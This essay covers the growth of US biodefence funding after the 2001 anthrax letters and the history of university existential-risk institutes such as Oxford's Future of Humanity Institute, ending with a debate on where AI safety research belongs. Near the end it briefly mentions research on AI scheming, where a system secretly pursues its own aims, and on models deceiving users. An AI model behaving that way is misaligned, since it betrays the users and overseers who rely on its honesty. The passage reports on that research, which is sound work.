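Soon after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to two US senators and several journalists. Five people died. Anthrax hardly ever passes from one person to another, so the letters could not have started an epidemic. But they led the Bush administration and Congress to conclude that the country needed drugs, vaccines and tests for germs that an enemy might release on purpose. Civilian biodefence spending across seven federal departments and agencies rose from $414 million in 2001 to an estimated $7.6 billion in 2005, far more than the $4.5 million with which the Ford Foundation had started the arms-control centres.

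The agency that mattered most to university microbiologists was the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which Anthony Fauci directed. It is part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The figures below come from NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005). The 2005 figures are the sums Congress had approved and the number of grants NIAID expected to support.

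| Fiscal year | Biodefence budget | Rest of budget | Biodefence research grants | Other research grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $42 million | $1,999 million | 95 | 3,242 |
| 2002 | $187 million | $2,153 million | 190 | 3,398 |
| 2003 | $1,162 million | $2,445 million | 491 | 3,478 |
| 2004 | $1,600 million | $2,542 million | 741 | 3,376 |
| 2005 | $1,658 million | $2,646 million | 887 | 3,280 |

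Biodefence's share of the institute's budget rose from 2% to 39% in three years. The 2003 figure excludes $371 million for buildings, which brings that year's total to the $1.5 billion that officials usually quoted.

From February 2002, NIAID asked panels of experts which pathogens to study. They put the gravest threats, such as smallpox, anthrax, botulism and plague, in Category A. Categories B and C held pathogens that were harder to use as weapons or less likely to cause widespread harm. The institute then invited proposals on these pathogens, set money aside for them and had its own special panels review them. The scale of these targeted grants was beyond what any foundation could match. Scientists could also propose other biodefence projects, which competed with all other applications in NIH's ordinary review.

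### The letter from 758 microbiologists

In March 2005 *Science* published *An open letter to Elias Zerhouni*, a protest to NIH's director by Altman, Bassler and colleagues. Its 758 signatories had held NIH grants in bacteriology or the study of fungi, or had helped review applications. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, organised the letter and collected its data from NIH's public database of grants.

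Ebright compared grants from 1996 to 2000 with grants from 2001 to January 2005. Grants that mentioned a priority bioweapon agent rose about fifteenfold, from 33 to 497. Grants on other disease-causing microbes fell 27%, from 627 to 457, and grants on model organisms, the microbes that biologists use to learn how cells work in general, fell 41%, from 490 to 289. Bonnie Bassler of Princeton pointed out that the anthrax attacks had killed five people, while diseases such as malaria and cholera kill vast numbers every year. Miller reports in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that 77 scientists in NIH's own laboratories supported the protest with a similar complaint, and that Zerhouni agreed to meet the organisers.

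NIAID replied that the money was new, that the administration had decided to spend it on biodefence, and that if NIH had not received it, the Department of Defense or the Department of Homeland Security would have. In California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*, Fauci adds that those departments would have spent it without the influence of NIH scientists or regular grant review.

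The institute also found real faults in Ebright's count. His second period was eight months shorter than his first. If grants had continued at the same rate for those eight months, the falls would have been about 16% and 32% instead of 27% and 41%. He also counted only grants reviewed by four of NIH's committees. By 2004, 30 committees were handling NIAID's applications on bacterial physiology, up from 21 in 2000, so some of the missing grants had probably gone to other committees. A search for "plague" finds every abstract that contains the word, even if the scientist doesn't work on the plague bacterium. After 2001 applicants had a good reason to mention bioterrorism, so the fifteenfold rise probably includes some relabelling.

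### Which side the data support

The budget data support NIAID and show no sign that it cut other programmes to pay for anthrax research. Its non-biodefence budget grew by 32% between 2001 and 2005, while NIH's grew by 31%. Growth slowed sharply after 2003, but it slowed across NIH, so biodefence was not the cause.

But that total covers HIV, allergies and immunology as well as bacteria, so it could hide a decline in the research the signatories cared about. NIAID's more detailed figures make a large decline unlikely. Between 2000 and 2004, its spending on tuberculosis roughly doubled, spending on the bacteria behind sepsis and hospital infections rose by 49%, and spending on salmonella nearly quadrupled. Part of this money came from the biodefence budget, because the priority list had grown to more than 50 organisms and included drug-resistant tuberculosis, influenza and several causes of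 food poisoning. Bacteriologists could often continue basic research if the bacterium they studied was on the list.

The signatories were right that the field was moving towards biodefence. From 2003 to 2005 the number of biodefence grants rose by 396, while the number of all other grants fell by 198, or 6%. The fall was far smaller than the letter suggested, but all the growth was in biodefence. NIAID blamed the fall on the rising cost of each grant at a time when its budget was no longer growing much. The journalist John Dudley Miller set out both sides' numbers in *Biodefense spending by the numbers* and thought they gave no clear picture.

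Training a microbiologist takes years, so in 2003 most of the people who could use the biodefence grants were already working on something else. The signatories had complained of a loss of investigators as well as funds. NIAID did not deny this, but answered that scientists always move into new fields, as influenza researchers had done when SARS appeared, and that the knowledge would be useful to everyone.

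The institute's success rates roughly indicate how many scientists responded. In 2004 it funded 316 biodefence applications, or 25.9% of those it received, and 845 other applications, or 23.5% of the rest. That implies about 1,200 biodefence applications and 3,600 others, so about a quarter of all applications were for biodefence. Three years earlier, biodefence had accounted for less than 3% of the institute's grants. The similar success rates also suggest that applicants had turned to biodefence for the funding until a biodefence proposal was only slightly more likely to succeed than any other.

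Carol Gross, who studies *E. coli* at the University of California, San Francisco, worried about microbiologists who did not move into biodefence. She told the university that she had kept her own grants but many excellent scientists had not, and that it was "very, very difficult for young people entering the field". About one in four applications succeeded both in biodefence and outside it, so young scientists would have struggled in biodefence too.

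### Who entered the field, and what it produced

Many of the priority pathogens were also on the legal list of "select agents", germs and toxins that could seriously threaten public health. Two laws passed after the attacks tightened the rules. Laboratories had to register before they could keep a select agent, and everyone with access had to pass an FBI check. Some scientists feared that the rules would drive researchers away just as the government was trying to attract them.

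Dias and colleagues tested this in 2010 by comparing published papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent. After 2002 more researchers published on anthrax and Ebola, more newcomers arrived each year, and more organisations worked together, so the rules had not emptied the field. But turnover among authors also rose, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research, so the surge was better at attracting people than keeping them. Some of those who left may have been students who finished a degree, and others may have tired of the paperwork or gone back to their old topics. Counts of authors cannot show why people left.

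The field also produced far fewer papers per dollar. *Pathogen Security*, a review of the rules and their effects, found that researchers published an average of 17 anthrax papers per million dollars before 2002 and 3 afterwards. For Ebola the figure fell from 14 to 6. It also fell for *Klebsiella*, from 26 to 17, so research was getting more expensive generally. If anthrax and Ebola had followed the same trend as *Klebsiella*, they would have yielded about 11 and 9 papers per million dollars, rather than 3 and 6.

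*Biosecurity laws hobble research*, The Scientist's report on the study, blames the two security laws for the fall, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. Dias and colleagues acknowledged that their data were soft, and they did not account for the kind of research the money funded. NIAID wanted products as well as papers, and developing a vaccine costs more than a laboratory study of a protein. Newcomers also had to learn to work with unfamiliar and dangerous organisms, which is part of the switching cost. And when a budget grows nearly thirtyfold in two years, spending rises before the papers appear.

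### More laboratories and more people with access

American laboratories that handle human pathogens follow one of four biosafety levels. Level 3 is for germs that can spread through the air and cause serious or fatal disease, such as anthrax. Level 4 is for the most dangerous germs, such as Ebola, and workers wear sealed suits or handle the germs inside sealed cabinets. People in the field call both levels high containment.

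The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, traced the growth of these laboratories in *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009). Between 2004 and 2008 the number of level 3 laboratories registered with the main select-agent programme rose from 415 to 1,362. Universities had the largest increase, from 120 to 474. NIAID paid for 13 regional level 3 laboratories at universities and for two national ones with level 4 space, in Boston and in Galveston, Texas. Before 1990 only two American institutions had level 4 laboratories. By June 2009 seven such laboratories were operating, and the total was due to reach 13.

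The number of people grew far more slowly. The programme had approved 8,335 people for access to select agents in 2004 and 10,365 in 2008, an increase of 24%. These totals include maintenance and security staff. A "laboratory" in the count could be one room or a whole suite. Full registration had only become compulsory in November 2003, so some of the early growth may have come from better records. But the surge was already well under way by 2004, and the increase leaves out anyone who had joined by then.

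Oversight did not keep up with the growth in laboratories. The programme had 25 inspectors in 2004 and 28 in 2008, while its budget fell from $14.2 million to $12.1 million. None of the 12 federal agencies GAO asked was responsible for tracking all the country's high-containment laboratories. Each agency had built what it thought it needed, and nobody had worked out how many laboratories the country needed as a whole. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) reported that this was still true and that the number of laboratories had continued to grow.

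### How protective research can spread the hazard

Research on protecting people against a pathogen usually requires the pathogen itself. To test an anthrax vaccine, for example, scientists vaccinate animals and then make them inhale spores. A government that expands this research therefore also increases the number of places that store the pathogen and the number of people who know how to grow it. An accident or deliberate misuse could then cause the outbreak that the research was meant to prevent. Arms control research did not have this problem, because the foundations' fellows studied nuclear weapons without handling them.

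The White House science office disputed both the growth in laboratories and the claim that expansion had raised the overall risk. According to CIDRAP's *GAO report reiterates biolab oversight gaps*, GAO replied that a new laboratory adds its own risk to the total, though it does not make existing ones more dangerous. If each laboratory had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident in any year, the country should expect one roughly every two and a half years with 415 laboratories and about every nine months with 1,362.

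The sum is correct, but it assumes that new laboratories are as risky as old ones, and GAO acknowledged that nobody knew whether they were. New buildings may be safer, but new staff may make more mistakes. If the risk depends mainly on the number of people handling pathogens, it grew by about a quarter between 2004 and 2008, not threefold. The expansion also had benefits, which a count of accidents leaves out. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (2009) warns that restricting new construction might improve security but slow research on treatments and public health.

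GAO examined several failures. Texas A&M University had not reported that its workers were exposed to select agents in 2006. Power cuts hit high-containment laboratories at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2007 and 2008. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus, which infects cattle but rarely people, escaped from the Pirbright site in England. GAO considered Britain's rules better than America's because a British laboratory had to notify a regulator before starting work with dangerous pathogens, but the Pirbright escape shows that such rules are not enough on their own.

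How much this matters to existential risk depends on the pathogen. Escaped anthrax would endanger the people who breathed it in, but the outbreak would probably end with them. A contagious pathogen could start a pandemic from a single infected worker, especially if scientists had altered it to spread more easily. For research on such pathogens, a small chance of an accident could outweigh a great deal of useful knowledge.

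### The anthrax letters and the insider problem

In August 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious-disease institute in Maryland, as the sole culprit in the anthrax attacks. Ivins had worked there for 28 years. He had helped to develop an anthrax vaccine for soldiers and was in charge of growing large quantities of spores for research. Early in the investigation he had analysed spores from the letters and advised the FBI. In 2003 he and two colleagues received the Defense Department's highest award for civilian staff, for solving problems in manufacturing the vaccine.

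The FBI said that Ivins had the skill and equipment to make the powder, and that he looked after a flask of highly purified spores that its scientists had linked genetically to the letters. But he killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. The Justice Department closed it in 2010, maintaining that he had acted alone. The following year, a National Research Council panel concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from. Other scientists had access to the flask, and some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have dried so much anthrax unnoticed. The FBI had also spent years pursuing the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, who had once worked at the same institute.

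These doubts are mostly about Ivins himself. The letters contained the Ames strain, which laboratories used to test vaccines, so the anthrax probably came from a research laboratory even if the FBI accused the wrong person. If so, the attack that prompted the expansion of biodefence came out of biodefence research. The expansion cannot have caused the attack, though, and Ivins had joined the institute long before 2001.

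The check on people who work with select agents was mainly a search of official databases for things like criminal convictions and long involuntary hospital stays. A respected scientist with a clean record would pass. Some institutions also monitored their staff's reliability, but GAO found that nobody had evaluated whether this worked. Intelligence officials told GAO that a determined scientist could easily take a small sample to an unregistered laboratory and grow more of it there. No agency was responsible for looking for such people in advance.

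### What was left when COVID-19 arrived

In 2005 NIAID was spending biodefence money on the SARS coronavirus, a relative of the virus that causes COVID-19. It could do so because it had stretched "biodefence" to cover new natural diseases. The wider definition made the programme much more useful in 2020 than one devoted to anthrax and smallpox would have been.

The biodefence buildings were also still in use in 2020. Scientists at NIAID's level 4 laboratory in Hamilton, Montana, which had opened by 2009, tested the antiviral drug remdesivir and an early COVID-19 vaccine in monkeys. Researchers had previously tried remdesivir against Ebola, and in October 2020 it became the first drug that American regulators fully approved for COVID-19. Some of this would surely have happened without the money that followed the anthrax letters, since NIAID had studied viruses for decades. The success of a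 few laboratories also does not show how many of the scientists who moved into biodefence in 2003 were still there 17 years later.

The United States handled other parts of the pandemic badly. Its public health agency sent out faulty test kits in February 2020, and for weeks officials could not tell how far the virus had spread. Research grants to microbiologists could not have fixed this. States had used public health money to build level 3 laboratories, and all 50 had at least one by 2009, but the laboratories could not detect the new virus without a working test.

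### Biodefence funding in 2026

The funding lasted for two decades. In early 2026 about a third of NIAID's $6.6 billion budget went to emerging diseases and biodefence, according to Nature's *Key US infectious-diseases centre to drop pandemic preparation*. That is about $2.2 billion a year. The 2005 figure of $1,658 million is equivalent to about $2.7 billion in 2025 prices, so spending had fallen somewhat after inflation but remained far above its level before the attacks.

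That may now change. *The new vision from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases* (Taubenberger, Powers and Bhattacharya, 2026) dropped biodefence and pandemic preparedness as one of the institute's three main areas. Jay Bhattacharya directs NIH, so this was official policy. The institute would concentrate on immunology and on the infectious diseases that Americans have today. Scientific American's *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'* reports that staff were told to remove the words "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from the institute's web pages, and that four employees expected both subjects to lose priority in an overhaul of its research projects. At a meeting on 30 January, Bhattacharya described the old priorities as Fauci's legacy.

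Scientists who lose biodefence grants will find it hard to replace them from NIH's general funds. The agency made 7,400 fewer grants in the 2026 fiscal year than in the year before, according to CIDRAP's *NIH sees 7,400 fewer grants during fiscal year 2026*.

Some of the money may go to the military instead. The Department of War and NIH's *Interagency Agreement* would have NIAID transfer funds to the Pentagon, which would award grants and contracts for drugs, tests and protective equipment against biological and other threats. CIDRAP's *Lawmakers criticize deal that would send NIH funds to Department of Defense* describes it as a ten-year deal that was not yet final and could give the Pentagon access to billions of dollars. Democrats in Congress objected in September 2026, and Representative Rosa DeLauro demanded that the administration end the agreement. Bhattacharya answered that NIAID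 would lead the work and that all of it would serve public health.

In 2005 Fauci had defended taking the biodefence money partly by arguing that another department would otherwise spend it. Under the new agreement NIH would keep the final say on products for civilians and the Pentagon on products for soldiers, but the Pentagon would choose the contractors and sign the contracts. A microbiologist who had moved into biodefence on an NIH grant might have to apply to the military for funding to continue that work.

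## Existential-risk institutes inside universities, 2005 to 2026

In 2005, the University of Oxford opened the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) to study threats to humanity as a whole. The institute initially had enough money to employ a few people for three years, but it lasted almost nineteen. When Oxford closed it in 2024, much of its largest grant was still unspent.

FHI's founder, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, had been writing about existential risks since about 2001. The donor, James Martin, had made his fortune in information technology and believed that the twenty-first century would make or break humanity. In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history, and a small part of it paid for FHI. Like Harvard's arms-control centre, FHI has a founding legend, in which the university seated Bostrom beside Martin at a dinner for donors.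 The journalist Tom Ough reports in *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025) that Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner happened when.

### What the founders wanted from a university

A university could make the subject respectable. In the 1990s, people had discussed superintelligent machines largely on mailing lists for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to live longer and become more capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on the dangers of AI, belonged to this circle. He had no academic standing, but he and Bostrom later co-wrote a chapter for a Cambridge University Press handbook. In a 2018 poem, Bostrom joked that his colleagues' odd habits were safe from ridicule in a place where people still wore mortar boards.

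The institute also attracted people who could have earned far more elsewhere. One Yale Law School graduate started as an unpaid intern doing office chores and then became a junior administrator.

Bostrom wanted to shield his researchers from the usual academic pressures, so they did not have to teach. He looked for people who could work across several subjects. Martin's money also helped with this, because it supported a school of institutes at Oxford whose staff met one another. The doctoral students FHI began to fund in 2018 came from law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology.

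Independence from sponsors was harder to get. Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist whom Bostrom hired in 2006, wrote the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). He recalls that the first few researchers sometimes had to work on less relevant topics to pay the bills. The European Union paid for a project on the ethics of improving human abilities. Later the reinsurance company Amlin paid £0.9 million for research into whether insurers' shared models of catastrophes could make them all fail together. The question was sensible, but Sandberg admits that it was not a natural fit for the institute.

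### From three researchers to forty

The institute's first conference on global catastrophic risks, in 2008, brought together people who had been studying asteroids, nuclear war, pandemics and AI separately. Bostrom then started a book on existential risk, but the chapter on AI kept growing until it became a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014), which was a bestseller and drew donors' attention.

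Until 2016, FHI had received a little over £4 million in total, apart from competitive research grants. About 60% came from Martin's school, and the rest came in equal parts from Amlin and private donors. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was about three times the total from those earlier sources, and the donation behind it was the largest Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had ever received. According to the EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute*, Open Philanthropy's grants came to more than $20 million by July 2022.

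By 2019 FHI had about 40 staff, as well as interns, summer fellows and visitors. Most researchers had contracts of two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that about 30% received an extension. He defends the short contracts as a way to take chances on unusual people, since Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone.

FHI also began to train newcomers, because many job applicants' interests were too narrow. The Research Scholars Programme, which the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt led from 2018, paid promising young researchers to spend two years at the institute. The political scientist Allan Dafoe had set up a programme on AI governance in 2017, and it grew into FHI's largest team.

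### The dispute with the Faculty of Philosophy

FHI belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, which controlled its hiring and accounts, although by then most of its researchers were not philosophers. Staff found the faculty unbearably slow. One administrator counted 308 emails between the approval of a small grant and the day FHI could spend it, and colleagues began using "the Oxford" as a unit for that amount of work. Sandberg says it was nearly impossible to hire senior researchers from outside philosophy.

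During the pandemic these delays had more serious consequences. Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher, led a project that forecast the first wave of COVID-19 for governments and the public. A donor offered to fund an expansion of the forecasts to the whole world, but Kulveit gave it up because the project would have needed outside software engineers and the university would have found the grant too complicated to accept.

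No one from the faculty has given a detailed public account of its side, so its grievances are known mainly from other people. Its chair since 2018, whose arrival several FHI staff associate with worsening relations, declined to speak to Ough. Many of the grievances are small. For example, FHI staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without filling in risk assessments. In the magazine article *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough reports that FHI bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges.

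The more serious criticism comes from people who had worked at FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior staff member, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, thought the philosophers valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that might improve the world. By all accounts Bostrom, who worked mostly at night and disliked interruptions, spent little time on relations with the faculty.

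In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising money. It sometimes relaxed the hiring freeze after negotiation, but FHI could no longer replace the people who left. Much of the £13.3 million went unspent because FHI could not use it to hire.

FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, and staff told Ough that the university took this badly. In 2021 the AI governance team left Oxford to escape the faculty's restrictions and became an independent non-profit, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

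Cotton-Barratt resigned that August. In a letter to Bostrom that he shared with colleagues, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who had put his own research ahead of the institute's relations with Oxford. Someone passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom thought the letter was well meant but estimated that it had set FHI back by about a year. By June 2022 the staff had shrunk to its 2017 size.

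### The closure and Oxford's explanation

In January 2023, after learning that a critic was about to release a racist email he had written in 1996, Bostrom published the email himself with an apology. Oxford suspended him and barred him from contacting his staff while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that his apology was sincere, and he went back to work.

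Senior staff had meanwhile been looking for a solution. They considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics, leaving the university, or hiring a chief executive so that Bostrom could concentrate on research. They hesitated to leave because they valued Oxford's name. They suspected the philosophers of blocking the move to physics, but Ough reports no proof of this.

In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher there, learned that FHI was closing in March 2024, from a university IT worker who had come to collect his computer. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In a closing statement on its website, staff blamed "increasing administrative headwinds". In a statement quoted by the Oxford Times, Bostrom called the closure "a death by bureaucracy".

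In its statement, Oxford said, "We regularly consider the best structures for conducting our academic research", and added that it had decided to close FHI after doing so. It acknowledged the institute's important contribution and said it expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. Bostrom says the university told him privately that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI and that the email had played no part in the decision, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

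The order of events supports part of this explanation. The freeze began more than two years before the email became public, so the email cannot have caused the original dispute, though it probably made it worse. The same is true of the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in late 2022, which embarrassed the effective altruism movement. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent donor to the movement's causes.

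Dislike of FHI's subject is not a good explanation either, because the same faculty housed a second institute that studied existential risk. Later in 2024 the faculty also took in a new Human-Centered AI Lab (HAI Lab). According to press coverage on the lab's website, its purpose was to bring philosophers and technologists together to work on AI. Ough regards the lab as FHI's replacement, with entirely new staff.

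Nearly everyone who has spoken about the dispute worked at FHI or sympathised with it, and the magazine that published Ough's article receives money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's main funder. The staff's admissions about their own side are therefore more credible than their complaints about the faculty. Sandberg lists relations with Oxford among the institute's failures: "We did not invest enough in university politics". In 2019 the staff listed possible threats to FHI's survival in a shared document, and many named administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze. Bostrom now wishes he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020.

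### The Global Priorities Institute

Oxford's Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened in January 2018 to study how people can do the most good. Open Philanthropy gave £2 million to start it, and two private donors promised another £2 million, according to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*. Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, was its founding director. GPI worked mainly in philosophy and economics, and later psychology, and its researchers wrote for the journals those disciplines already respected. Ough called it "less zany" than FHI and easier for other academics to understand.

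In a 2023 paper in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, one of its researchers, David Thorstad, challenged a common argument for working on existential risk, that the higher the risk, the more it matters to reduce it. If humanity has a 20% chance of dying out in every century, it can expect to survive 4 centuries on average (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on). Removing all the risk from the present century raises the average to 5. The gain would also be one century if the risk were 10% or 50%, because people saved now would still face every later danger. The gain can be astronomically large only if the risk falls sharply after the present period, which many people who work on existential risk assume it will.

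Open Philanthropy was funding GPI while a GPI staff member questioned a main reason for Open Philanthropy's grants on existential risk. This is a good example of the independence that founders hoped to find in a university.

The Global Priorities Institute held 20 academic workshops and ran a summer fellowship for early-career researchers. It also employed young economists before they began their doctorates. The institute's closing page lists 14 places they went on to, including Stanford, MIT, two at Chicago and two at the London School of Economics. This is an impressive record for a small programme, but people good enough to join it might have reached the same universities anyway. The list also gives only universities, so it doesn't show how many of these economists still study catastrophic risks.

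In 2023 the economist Eva Vivalt became director of the Global Priorities Institute. She explained in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was on leave from the University of Toronto and planned to return in the autumn to teach. She later resigned for personal reasons, and Adam Bales, one of the institute's philosophers, was to stand in for her.

GPI closed at the end of July 2025 without giving a public reason. Before she left, Vivalt had acknowledged that money had become harder to find, but she denied that this was why GPI had decided to run one of its fellowships less often. She said the fellowship had taken up a great deal of researchers' time and that most of the benefit had come from a few outstanding participants. Tighter funding and a change of director may both have contributed to the closure, but neither is an established cause.

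### Cambridge, Berkeley and Stanford

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. Ó hÉigeartaigh came from FHI to become its first executive director. Tallinn provided early funding, and research grants later paid for postdoctoral posts. CSER began in an interdisciplinary centre at Cambridge, so it did not have to follow a single department's norms. Its staff helped to start the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which opened in 2016 with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust. Both centres have been part of the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity since 2023.

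Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in 2016. Open Philanthropy gave it about $5.5 million to start. Estimates of CHAI's size range from 10 to 18 people. Doctoral students do much of the research, and they earn ordinary computer science degrees and can look for ordinary jobs in the field. Among its former students, Dylan Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT, Rohin Shah joined Google DeepMind, and Adam Gleave founded the non-profit FAR.AI.

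The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative was mainly for students. Two professors, Paul Edwards and Stephen Luby, taught a course called Preventing Human Extinction, and the initiative paid students to do summer research under a mentor. A programme like this needs few permanent posts and little from the university beyond rooms and some professors' time. The initiative's most lasting product was probably MATS, an AI safety training fellowship that started under its name and later became independent.

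### Which institutes last

| Institute | Opened | Where it belonged | Main early money | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | 2005 | Oxford, Faculty of Philosophy | James Martin | Closed in April 2024 |
| CSER | 2012 | Cambridge, interdisciplinary centre | Jaan Tallinn | Part of a larger institute since 2023 |
| CHAI | 2016 | Berkeley, computer science | Open Philanthropy | Listed as active in 2025 |
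| GPI | 2018 | Oxford, Faculty of Philosophy | Open Philanthropy | Closed in July 2025 |
| Stanford initiative | About 2020 | Stanford, led by two professors | Open Philanthropy, for fellowships | Its main training fellowship became independent |

Money alone did not keep FHI open, although the institute was one of the best-funded groups in its field when the trouble started. Open Philanthropy, like Ford when Cornell did not keep its promise, had little power once the host institution stopped cooperating, and its appeal to the vice-chancellor seems to have made matters worse.

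How an institute is funded may matter more than how much money it receives. Harvard's and Stanford's arms-control centres had endowments, which continued to fund them after their first donors lost interest. FHI relied on fixed-term grants and employed people on fixed-term contracts, so the faculty could close it by letting the contracts run out. Even with an endowment, though, FHI would still have faced the hiring freeze.

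An institute probably also does better if its host understands its work. Computer scientists know how to judge Russell's students, whereas Oxford's philosophers had to approve the appointments of engineers and biologists. GPI is a partial exception, since it did the kind of work philosophers respect but lasted only seven years, compared with FHI's nineteen. But nobody knows whether GPI closed because of its host, and with only five institutes, at four universities and with donors from three countries, any pattern could be due to chance.

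The Centre for the Governance of AI left the university, and Sandberg reports that it has had great success on its own. FHI could have followed it, but the centre left with a clear subject and a team already in place. FHI worked on everything from pandemics to alien life and might have found donors harder to convince.

### What outlived FHI

Most FHI researchers left after one contract, even in its good years, so they had been moving to other organisations long before the institute closed. Jan Leike spent time there before helping to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. He later led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. Dafoe went to Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, an early member of his governance team, went to OpenAI and then to the UK's AI Security Institute.

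The older researchers mostly kept working on the same subjects too. Sandberg joined a new institute for futures research in Stockholm. Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, a popular book on existential risk, took up AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, which James Martin had also funded. Ough probably means Forethought Research when he lists Ord and Fin Moorhouse, a younger colleague, at the Forethought Foundation in 2025. The foundation, a separate organisation, had closed the year before, according to the EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation*.

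Ough counts dozens of former FHI staff at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. That is good evidence of persistence, since they kept working on the subject after FHI stopped paying them, but weaker evidence that FHI was the cause. Sandberg says that the short contracts tended to select people who "truly loved the intellectual work", and such people might well have entered the field anyway. Nobody has compared FHI's scholars with the applicants it turned down.

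The claim that FHI influenced the field's early growth is easier to defend, because in 2005 researchers had few other places to work on existential risk. It seems reasonable to conclude, as Ough does, that AI governance would still have emerged without the institute, but later and with fewer trained people.

FHI's influence may also have done harm. Sam Altman, who went on to run OpenAI, called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI, and the book may have convinced people like him that very powerful AI was worth building. Demis Hassabis, at least, was interested before the book came out, since he presented at FHI's 2011 conference soon after founding DeepMind. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, considers much of FHI's research poor and perhaps harmful, because researchers divided danger into separate topics such as AI and pandemics instead of studying which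 institutions produce it. Bostrom says it is too early to tell whether the institute did good.

### Does AI safety research belong in universities?

Few AI safety researchers today work in an institute like FHI. Many work for AI companies or for non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that the field lost something by leaving such institutes. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the research the article criticises, so the article does not obviously serve its funder's interests.

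Researchers have strong practical reasons to leave universities. Training one of the most advanced models in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which no computer science department could afford. The average doctoral stipend in computer science was about a fifth of the median pay of OpenAI's technical staff. Academic publishing is also slow for a field that moves as fast as AI. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, points out that even the quickest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compares to three years in other fields.

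The cost of training is only part of the explanation. A researcher who wants to know why a model deceives its users can often study an existing model instead of building one. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the best models, but some company employees report having little more access than academics. Philosophy and policy research needs hardly any computing power, and FHI's governance team left Oxford because of the university's administration.

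Critics of the move worry most about who reviews the research. In a company, lawyers and communications staff may read a paper before anyone outside can. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would come across, and that researchers avoided projects they expected to have trouble publishing. Another former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. Both spoke anonymously, and their accounts cover only one company.

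Non-profits are free of that pressure, but they depend on a small group of donors, and their researchers often know one another socially. In 2025 a group of scientists warned that studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, could repeat the mistakes of research on ape language fifty years earlier. The ape researchers had hoped to find language and read too much into what the animals did. The group thought that safety researchers who already expected dangerous AI might do the same with ambiguous AI behaviour. They took the danger seriously and wanted better evidence for it.

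Krueger had asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual machine-learning venues. Some said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Others said they did not know how to write such papers or were too busy. The first answer supports the critics, because people who already work together are the least likely to notice an assumption they all share.

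Defenders of the move reply that academic review in computer science is not very good. Reviewers are overworked and unpaid, and so many use ChatGPT to do the job that a leading conference has condemned the practice. Machine-learning researchers at universities also post their papers online before review, and colleagues have often read the important ones before a conference accepts them. Safety researchers have their own online forums, where they can get criticism within hours, though mostly from people who share their outlook.

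Being based at a university does not guarantee outside scrutiny either. In the 2019 exercise on threats to FHI, one of the more popular entries was that too much of its research stayed in private documents and had little effect on anyone else. Non-profits can also submit papers to the same conferences as professors. FHI's own researchers had started publishing at AI conferences partly because AI specialists doubted that AI safety involved any real science.

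Universities have a clearer advantage in that their researchers can disagree with the field and still have a career. Thorstad's papers counted towards an academic reputation whether or not Open Philanthropy liked them. A non-profit whose donors want to prevent human extinction has less reason to hire someone who doubts that preventing it is as valuable as the donors think.

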